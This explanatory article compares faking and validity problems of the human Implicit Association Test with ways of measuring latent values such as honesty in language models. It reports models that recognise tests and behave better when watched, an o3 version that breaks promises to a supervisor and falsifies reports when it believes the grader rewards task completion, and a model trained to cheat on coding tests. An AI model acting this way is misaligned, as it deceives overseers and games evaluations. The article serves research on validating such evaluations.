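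Ratings of whole studies are a crude test of the theory, though. Friese and colleagues point out that one person may eat a tempting snack on impulse and another only after some thought. They list conditions under which implicit measures have predicted behaviour better, including alcohol, time pressure and low working memory capacity. But they drew the list from papers that reported such effects, so it probably under-represents studies that looked for them and found none. Axt and colleagues found some support for this pattern in their much larger sample.

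Deliberation may also fail to remove an automatic reaction. Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT predicted behaviour better in studies where it agreed more closely with self-report. They suggest that implicit associations may influence behaviour by shaping people's conscious judgements. For example, an interviewer who instantly dislikes an applicant can spend most of an hour's deliberation finding reasons to reject them.

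### Can people fake an IAT?

People taking an implicit test for the first time usually can't fake the result. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures* describes faking on a first attempt as almost impossible. *The autobiographical IAT*, a review of a version of the Implicit Association Test that checks whether a memory is true, reports an experiment in which participants committed a mock crime and then tried to look innocent. Many succeeded, but only after the researchers had taught them how.

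A subject can lower the D score by slowing down on the easier pairing. In the earlier example of someone who averages 700 milliseconds on one pairing and 850 on the other, adding 150 milliseconds to every response in the faster pairing brings the score to zero.

People can also work this out after some practice. *IAT faking indices revisited* (Röhner, Holden and Schütz, 2022) analysed data from 750 people who took an IAT about extraversion twice. The first time, everyone answered honestly. The second time, one group imagined applying for an attractive job after a year of unemployment and tried to look extraverted. Another group imagined a job they didn't want but couldn't refuse without losing their benefits, and tried to look introverted. Nobody told either group how to fake the test.

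The average D score rose from 0.19 to 0.50 in the group faking extraversion and fell from 0.24 to −0.20 in the group faking introversion. It stayed at 0.21 in a group that answered honestly both times. (The paper prints the 0.24 as −0.24, but this must be a mistake because it also reports that the three groups did not differ at the start.) Slowing down on the pairing they wanted to look weak worked for both faking groups, but making deliberate mistakes worked only for those faking extraversion.

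A faked score can look as reliable as an honest one. The correlation between two halves of the test, a measure of reliability, rose slightly from .78 to .82 among people faking extraversion, though it fell from .85 to .66 among those faking introversion.

The IAT still resists faking better than a questionnaire does. *Lying on the Dissection Table* reports that researchers have found more evidence of faking on self-reports than on IATs. In most of these experiments, researchers tell participants to fake, but *Uninstructed BIAT faking when ego depleted or in normal state* describes one in which they only gave participants a reason to. Those whose answers seemed too favourable to doping in sport would have to attend a tedious training programme. This threat led participants to fake a questionnaire successfully, but not a short version of the IAT.

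### Does a language model have automatic responses?

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can use more computation if it writes out its reasoning before answering than if it has to answer immediately. It can also respond to what it has already written. Reasoning is therefore a fair counterpart to opportunity in the MODE model, and training against stereotyped answers can serve as a counterpart to motivation.

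The comparison with people fails because control works differently in language models. In the MODE model, people have an automatic reaction and may then override it. But training changes a language model's immediate answers too, and a refusal often begins with the first word. So an answer without reasoning doesn't show what the model would have favoured before that training. Finding that out requires testing the earlier version, as Sun and colleagues did with Llama 3.

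### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, built a closer equivalent of the IAT, which they call the Reasoning Model IAT. Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two categories, then gives a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model has to sort one name, such as Steve. Other prompts reverse the rule. The rule determines the correct answer, so the answer shows nothing about the model's leaning. Lee and Lai instead counted the tokens that the model wrote while reasoning:

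d = (mean tokens under the reversed rule − mean tokens under the usual rule) ÷ pooled standard deviation

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 126.27 tokens when it had to pair flowers with "unpleasant" and insects with "pleasant", and 63.94 when the pairings were reversed. Dividing the difference of 62.33 by the pooled standard deviation of 59.74 gives an effect size (d) of 1.04.

Lee and Lai gave ten such tests to five models, with 20 wordings of the sorting question. These are the effect sizes for five of the tests:

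| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant (first of three tests) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
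| Young and old people, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Four of the models usually wrote more under the reversed rule, and o3-mini wrote 53% more on average. The race effects were small except in o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more under the usual rule in all the tests about race and gender.

Lee and Lai interpret extra tokens as extra effort, like a slow response on the IAT. But a model may also write more because it is checking whether an odd instruction was a mistake. An office worker told to file invoices under "holidays" would probably hesitate too, regardless of their attitude to invoices. Lee and Lai did not compare the token counts with any decisions, so we don't know whether a model with a high score treats people differently. The models also weren't told to hurry, which makes their reasoning less like the quick responses the IAT requires.

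### What Claude wrote while taking the test

Claude's reasoning suggests that it often recognised what the test was about. A statistical analysis of topics classed 88% of its reasoning as about bias, compared with less than 4% for each of the other three models whose reasoning was available. Claude wrote "IAT" in its reasoning for 1,672 answers, about 16% of the answers it gave without refusing. DeepSeek-R1 did so seven times, and gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 never did.

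Naming the test can't explain all of Claude's unusual results. The reversal was largest in the three gender tests, where Claude wrote "IAT" only twice. It may have recognised a stereotype in those tests without naming the test.

On race, the link between recognition and longer reasoning is harder to judge because Claude refused most of the prompts that used the stereotyped rule. Lee and Lai conclude that recognition does not line up with the token counts, because Claude named the IAT more often under the reversed rule (1,231 times across all tests, against 441) but wrote more tokens under the stereotyped one. However, these figures leave out refusals. Among the race prompts Claude did answer, their data imply that it named the IAT about 69% of the time under the stereotyped rule and just under half the time under the reversed one, so recognition and longer reasoning did go together.

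Refusals also make the race scores doubtful. Claude answered only about 21% of the race prompts with the stereotyped rule, compared with 86% of those with the reversed rule. Whatever led it to answer those few stereotyped prompts may also have made it write more. By contrast, 85% of o3-mini's refusals came under the reversed rule. Lee and Lai think this model resists going against stereotypes, but it may have refused because the reversed rule also pairs White names with unpleasant words.

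### Does reasoning change the associations?

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the answers instead of the length of the reasoning. They ran Bai and colleagues' word-association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning. A score of 1 means a perfectly stereotyped split and 0 an even one:

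| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The two OpenAI models may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no such switch, so they told it to think step by step.

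Apsel and Jones had a theoretical reason to expect a reduction. People learn some patterns without noticing and do worse at using them when they have to explain their thinking. Earlier research had found a similar effect in language models. If stereotypes are such patterns, reasoning might weaken all learned associations, including harmless ones.

To check, they used neutral words that tend to appear alongside positive or negative ones. "Cause" often comes before words such as "damage", and "restore" before words such as "peace". Reasoning did not significantly change how the models paired these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones, and the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly. This second experiment was much smaller, with eight such words and 50 runs per model in each condition, but it gives no sign of a general weakening.

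A more likely explanation is that reasoning lets some models notice a stereotype and apply what they learned in training. The score fell most for race and guilt, followed by gender and careers. It hardly changed for skin tone or weight, where words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. This pattern resembles the one in the camera experiment, where time to think helped only people who also had a motive. But Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning itself, and it remains unclear why Gemini and Llama did not change.

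They acknowledge that the reasoning models may be less biased or may only give better answers on this test. The study included no decisions that could distinguish these possibilities. Either way, a score obtained without reasoning may not describe a product that reasons before it answers, and vice versa.

### Two ways to recognise a test

Many models have probably been trained on text that includes both the IAT's words and descriptions of the usual results. Researchers have published the word lists in many papers since 1998, and Lee and Lai took theirs from these studies. A person needs practice or advice to fake an IAT, but a model's training text may already include the advice. Familiar words could push the model's score in either direction, by prompting it to repeat the published result or to avoid it.

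A model may also recognise that a prompt is a test without having seen the items, since few ordinary users ask a chatbot to assign 14 shuffled words to Julia or Ben. AI companies and outside testers have found that recent models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some also behave better when they take a prompt to be a test.

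If a model recognises a word-association prompt as a bias test, its score may show how it answers such tests rather than how it treats people. Using new words avoids familiar test items, but a prompt with two contrasting groups and a list of good and bad qualities still looks like a test.

Researchers can measure token probabilities before the model deliberates in writing, but the model has already processed the whole prompt by then. A familiar list can make the published pairing more probable, just as "To be, or not" makes "to be" more probable. Signs of a test can also shift the probabilities towards a cautious answer.

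Probes don't depend on what a model chooses to write, but the model's activations can also change when it recognises a test. If all the training examples for a fairness probe look like bias tests, the probe may learn to detect bias tests. Even a good probe, if used only on test prompts, would show how the model represents a situation during a test, and the model might represent the same situation differently in ordinary use.

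Better disguise would reduce these problems, but a disguised test can still be unreliable or measure the wrong thing. In an ink-blot test, people say what they see in a blot, and few can guess what the psychologist will infer from their answers. Yet Friese and colleagues note that such tests are often too unreliable to predict what an individual will do. A researcher could also try to measure a model's honesty by having it choose between a blue vase and a green one. The model would be very unlikely to guess the purpose, but its choice would not be evidence of honesty.

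## How can a measure of latent AI values be validated?

Suppose a company wants to know which of 40 language models will be honest with its customers, and a research team offers to measure this with a probe. For each model, the team trains a probe on the model's choices between everyday tasks, as Gilg and colleagues did, so a higher output means that the model is more likely to choose a task. The model then reads 200 pairs of actions, such as telling a customer about a billing error and keeping quiet about it. The team calculates:

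honesty score = (average output for honest actions − average output for dishonest actions) ÷ standard deviation of the outputs

The team says this score measures how much a model values honesty. The probe and its results are invented, but most of its potential problems have occurred in published studies.

### What would count against the claim?

"Values honesty" could mean that a model volunteers awkward facts, or only that it approves of honesty when asked. The team defines it as a lasting tendency to avoid giving people false beliefs, even when a false belief would help the model finish its task. By this definition, a model that hides a billing error is dishonest, but one that repeats a common misconception or refuses to reveal a password is not.

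Before it sees any data, the team also has to write down which results would count against its claim, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. For example, the probe has failed if a model trained to deceive customers scores as high as the others. With the Implicit Association Test (IAT), it was unclear what level of agreement with questionnaires would count against the test.

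Researchers who test language models can also explain away bad results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that theories of how human personality traits group together fit language models' answers poorly. It adds that the questionnaires may be at fault and that models may still have the traits. That may be true, but if a team can blame the method for every bad result, no result can count against its claim.

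### Choosing the behaviour first

The criterion is the model's behavior in 120 office tasks where telling the truth has a downside. In one, the model's code has failed a test and the user asks whether it works. The team records how often each model tells the person what they need to know. It finalizes the tasks and scoring rules before calculating any honesty scores.

A validation study should also fix the probe, including its layer, before testing it, unlike Didenko and colleagues, who tried every layer and reported the best one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a safer procedure. It built ten probes on an ordinary model, chose a layer for each using separate data from that model, and then applied the probes unchanged to a version trained to have a known property.

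Some studies report predictive validity without observing any behaviour. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four models a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon and concluded that the answers generally met every standard of validity they tested. But they measured the outcome, intention to buy, with four more items from the same questionnaire. Because the models had given nearly identical answers each time, the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. A model that only tried to stay consistent with its earlier answers would produce many of the expected correlations.

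The result can also depend on who scores the behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had both people and language models rate how 25 models behaved. On responsiveness (roughly, how well a model engages with and adapts to the user), self-report correlated .53 with the language models' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .04), but a researcher using only language models as judges would have concluded that self-report worked well. Our team should have people rate the behaviour in at least some of the office tasks.

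### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

To check reliability, the team compares scores from two halves of the 200 pairs, then rewords the pairs and changes the system prompt. It also has to retrain each probe on a different sample of the model's choices, because two probes trained in the same way may give the same model different scores. This problem doesn't arise with an IAT, which stays the same from one participant to the next. If the reliabilities are low, the attenuation formula shows how much they could have weakened a correlation.

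High reliability is weak evidence of validity by itself. The five scales in Contreras's questionnaire had internal consistencies of at least .93, but self-report correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings of behaviour (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of about .55 to .78.

### Several values, several methods

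In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Our team does this for honesty, kindness and caution, using probes and self-report. A real study should include more methods, but two are enough to show how the table works:

| | Probe: honesty | Probe: kindness | Probe: caution | Self-report: honesty | Self-report: kindness |
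|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: kindness | .55 | | | | |
| Probe: caution | .30 | .25 | | | |
| Self-report: honesty | **.40** | .22 | .15 | | |
| Self-report: kindness | .25 | **.35** | .10 | .50 | |
| Self-report: caution | .12 | .08 | **.45** | .25 | .20 |

The bold figures show how well the two methods agree on the same value. Campbell and Fiske's criteria require each bold figure to be:

- clearly above zero
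- higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods, such as the .25 between the honesty probe and self-reported kindness
- higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method, such as the .55 between the honesty and kindness probes

Caution passes all three tests, but honesty fails the last because the honesty probe correlates more strongly with the kindness probe than with self-reported honesty. Both probes may respond to whatever people approve of. It's also possible that honest models really are kinder, since self-reported honesty and kindness correlate at .50. To help distinguish these explanations, the team could add pairs in which honesty is unkind, such as telling a proud author that their novel is dull.

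A table based only on probes would have missed this. Zhang and colleagues check that each value probe responds most to its own value. This check is useful, but it relies on only one method, so it cannot show how much of a score comes from that method.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the full criteria to language models playing assigned characters. Different methods of measuring the same trait agreed well, with an average correlation of .73. Of 360 comparisons, 99% met the first criterion, but only 68% met all three. On two other datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to distinguish from other traits. Agreement is easier to get here than in a test of values because the researchers had told the models which character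 to play.

Weak correlations between different traits are evidence of discriminant validity only if the methods agree when they measure the same trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automated ways of scoring psychological profiles. The two methods' scores correlated only .06 on average for the same trait, and about as weakly for different traits. The paper takes the second result to mean that neither method systematically confuses the traits, but random scores would also correlate weakly across traits.

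### Honest in one place, or honest to the grader?

The 120 office tasks come from three settings, and the team runs each in a fresh session so that the model can't see the pairs of actions it read earlier. The probe's correlation with honest behaviour is .28 in customer service, .32 in coding and .02 in negotiation, and .30 across all the tasks. The team can say that the probe predicts honesty a little in customer service and coding. But the team defined honesty as a lasting tendency, so the negotiation result counts against its claim.

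A model may be honest in all three settings because it learned that honest answers get good grades in training, not because it values honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They swapped the two preferences in the documents for a second copy. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise the test or disbelieve what it was told.

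Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

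Our team could not have distinguished these motives with its office tasks. If the late version believed the tasks rewarded honesty, it would behave well, and its behavior would seem to validate a probe that gave it a high score. The team should therefore include tasks where the model has reason to think a lie would earn a better grade.

### What does the probe add to asking?

In the invented data, self-report correlates .45 with behaviour, the probe correlates .30 with behaviour, and the two measures correlate .40 with each other. Self-report alone explains .45² = 20.3% of the variance in behaviour. Together, the two measures explain:

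(0.45² + 0.30² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) = 0.1845 ÷ 0.84 = 0.220

Adding the probe to self-report raises the explained variance from 20.3% to about 22.0%. The probe explains 9% by itself, but most of that overlaps with what self-report explains. If the two measures had been uncorrelated, the probe would have added the full 9 percentage points.

An increase of 1.7 points is slightly less than the 2.5 that four indirect tests added in the study by Axt and colleagues. Sometimes the increase disappears. In *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, Schimmack discusses a study of 1,057 people in which IAT scores correlated .17 with voting intentions in the 2008 US presidential election. Once the analysis included political orientation, direct questions about racial attitudes still improved the prediction, but the IAT did not. This test may be too strict, since racial attitudes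 can influence political orientation.

A weak questionnaire makes a probe look better. If self-report correlated only .09 with behaviour, as in Contreras's study, the same probe would raise the explained variance from 0.8% to 9.1%. Oswald and colleagues made a similar complaint about the questionnaires in IAT studies. The team should compare its probe with the best questions it can write, and with simple alternatives such as token probabilities, which did as well as probes in *Telling FIBS*.

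### Forty models are not forty cases

The team would need about 360 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-point increase, but it has only 40, and they aren't independent.

Repeating the test doesn't help much. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini, but they came from only 350 prompts, so each prompt produced about 25 responses. Responses to the same prompt tended to be alike, with a correlation of .171. The usual correction is called the design effect:

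design effect = 1 + (responses per prompt − 1) × correlation = 1 + 24.2 × 0.171 ≈ 5.15

The 8,830 responses therefore carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. They still come from only eight versions of one company's model. Contreras collected more than 258,000 answers to questionnaire items but based the conclusions on a sample size of 25, one for each model.

Different models can also descend from the same original model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture that descended from just six original models. It also describes statistical tests that can detect shared ancestry from the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training. Models without a common ancestor may still make similar mistakes because they learn from similar data. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images, and found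 that their errors were only as varied as those of fewer than three independent models. The number could be quite different for honesty, but researchers who test 17 models should not assume that they have 17 independent cases.

Suppose our 40 models come from eight companies, with five models each. If models from the same company correlate .5 on probe scores and .5 on behaviour, the correlation in the formula is roughly .5 × .5 = .25. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 40 models count as about 20 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .30 between probe scores and behaviour would run from about −.16 to .66.

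Differences between companies can also create a correlation even if the probe detects nothing about honesty. For example, one company might train its models to admit mistakes and also use a training method that happens to raise probe scores. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) repeatedly shuffles scores only among models from the same family and tests whether the real correlation is higher than the shuffled ones. This check would help here because a correlation that comes entirely from differences between families will fail it. Contreras instead repeated the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn.

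### A score of zero

A model with an honesty score of zero has the same average probe output for honest and dishonest actions. We can't infer from this alone that the model doesn't care either way. Blanton and Jaccard warned psychologists about this kind of inference in 2006. They call a metric arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score puts someone on the underlying dimension, or how large a difference on that dimension one point represents.

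Blanton and Jaccard's *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* illustrates the problem with an invented measure of height. If you know only that an object scores 8,400, you can't tell how tall it is. Once you learn that your father scores 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800, you can infer that the object is taller than your father and shorter than the house. The score is 40 × (height in feet + 200), so the object is ten feet tall. The measure was perfectly reliable and valid from the start, but its scores had no meaning until someone connected them to familiar things.

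Ranking models by their scores on an honesty probe doesn't show how often any of them lies. A model that scores higher than 90% of the others may still lie often, because the others may lie even more.

There is evidence that a score of zero on the IAT does not indicate equal treatment of groups. In *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice* (2015), Blanton and colleagues reanalysed published studies and found that people whose behaviour favoured neither group tended to have positive scores.

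In *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior*, Schimmack found a larger gap in earlier data from Axt and colleagues. Participants took a short version of the IAT, then accepted or rejected 60 applicants to an academic honour society after seeing their photographs and academic records. As expected, people with more pro-White scores were less favourable to Black applicants. But people who scored zero favoured Black applicants, and so did people with average scores, which are labelled moderately pro-White. Even the highest scorers did not discriminate against Black applicants. Scores can therefore correlate with behaviour as expected even when their labels describe that behaviour incorrectly.

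Greenwald and colleagues' defence of the zero point doesn't contradict this. They tested whether zero means equally strong associations, and someone with balanced associations may still treat two groups differently. The participants in the honour society task may also have tried hard to avoid looking prejudiced, so equal treatment might correspond to a different score in another task. Jost accepts that there are no clear cut-offs between biased and unbiased, but doesn't think this counts against the IAT. Blanton and Jaccard agree that an arbitrary metric is fine for testing theories. It becomes a problem when someone uses a score to tell a person how biased they are, or to tell a company buying a model how biased or honest the model is.

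The same problem affects AI scores. In Katô and Miyao's experiments, a word embedding that scored zero for gender bias still produced a noticeable gap in an application. Our team can look for the neutral point by having the models choose between an honest and a dishonest reply. Suppose the results fit this line:

share of honest choices = 0.65 + 0.20 × honesty score

A model that scores zero is honest 65% of the time. An even split corresponds to a score of −0.75, so a model that scores −0.5 is still honest more than half the time. In a task where lying is more useful, a model that scores zero might be honest only 35% of the time, and an even split would correspond to a score of +0.75. The probe therefore has no single neutral point, and the team should report how models with a given score behave in each task.

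### Checking the probe against a known value

AI researchers can test a measure by training a model to have a particular value or hidden objective, then checking whether the measure detects it. They call such models "model organisms," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Psychologists can test the IAT this way only by giving people prejudices about invented groups in a laboratory.

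According to Szablewski and colleagues, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in 2025 in which teams identified such a model's hidden objective, partly by inspecting the features in its activations. Højmark and colleagues used the same approach to check their measure before applying it to o3. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and confirmed separately that each version had learned its aim.

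The researchers' original measure failed the check. They changed a model's beliefs about one authority at a time, and its coding style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority they chose. The models' reasoning showed why. For example, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. If the researchers had not tested models whose aims they knew, they might have mistaken this for obedience to EU law.

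They therefore set two authorities against each other, as in the promise experiment. On short programming tasks, this measure identified the right authority for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the score for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this happened mainly because that version had learned its aim less thoroughly than the others. The original gpt-oss-120b's score also favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users. This is the zero-point problem again, because the change from the original model was more informative than the sign of the score.

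Our team can run a similar check. Another group trains some copies of a model to admit serious mistakes and others to hide them, and doesn't tell us which is which. It also trains some copies to be kinder without becoming more honest. The honesty scores should differ between the first two kinds of copy and hardly change for the third.

### Do implanted values resemble ordinary ones?

Passing this check would be weaker evidence for a measure if implanted values are unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. They then tried to identify the quirks from the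 models' activations.

How well this worked depended heavily on the training. One technique, which uses a second language model to describe the activations of the first, identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts with directly trained models, but only 16.3% with models that had learned it from another model's answers. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers had mixed the examples into a realistic stage of the model's original training. No training method consistently produced the models whose quirks were easiest to find, so a probe that works on one implanted value may fail when the same value is implanted differently. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a food preference is much simpler than honesty.

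Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time, although one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. One method of reading activations worked better on models that had retained more general ability. So an implanted value can be unrealistically hard to find as well as unrealistically easy. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the model still has its knowledge, can hold a conversation, and writes and processes text much as the original model does. None of the 11 earlier studies they reviewed had fully reported how well its models could still chat.

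Researchers can also test the measure on models that acquired a tendency while learning something else. Højmark and colleagues did this with a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one trained to cheat. Nobody had trained this model to follow the grader's preferences on coding style, so the result is better evidence that the measure works outside its own test cases.

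If our honesty probe can't separate copies of the model that clearly lie from copies that clearly don't, the team should abandon it or claim less for it. Success is harder to interpret, because a probe that passes this test may still miss dishonesty that develops in ordinary training.

### Agreeing on the test with a critic

The team that built the probe has a reason to want it to work, and has made many choices that could favor it. An adversarial collaboration brings in someone who expects the probe to fail. The two sides agree on the tasks, the models, the self-report questions and the analysis, and each records its predictions. Chetvergov and colleagues set some of their reporting rules before they saw any outcomes. This also limits the choices researchers can make afterwards, but a critic may notice loopholes that they would miss.

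Axt and colleagues' collaboration on the IAT left room for both optimistic and pessimistic readings of the results, and for Schimmack's objection about method variance. An agreement about the honesty probe should therefore specify the statistical model, including which measures may share method variance, and what each side will conclude from each possible result.

Suppose the team predicts that the probe will add at least 5 percentage points to what self-report explains, and the critic predicts less than 1. They agree to count anything in between as unresolved. Before collecting data, they should work out whether the study could distinguish the two predictions. A study of 40 related models could not, because an observed increase of 1.7 points would be compatible with both. They could put more weight on a blind test with trained copies, where differences in honesty can be much larger. A third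 group would train the copies and keep the answers secret until both sides had submitted their predictions.
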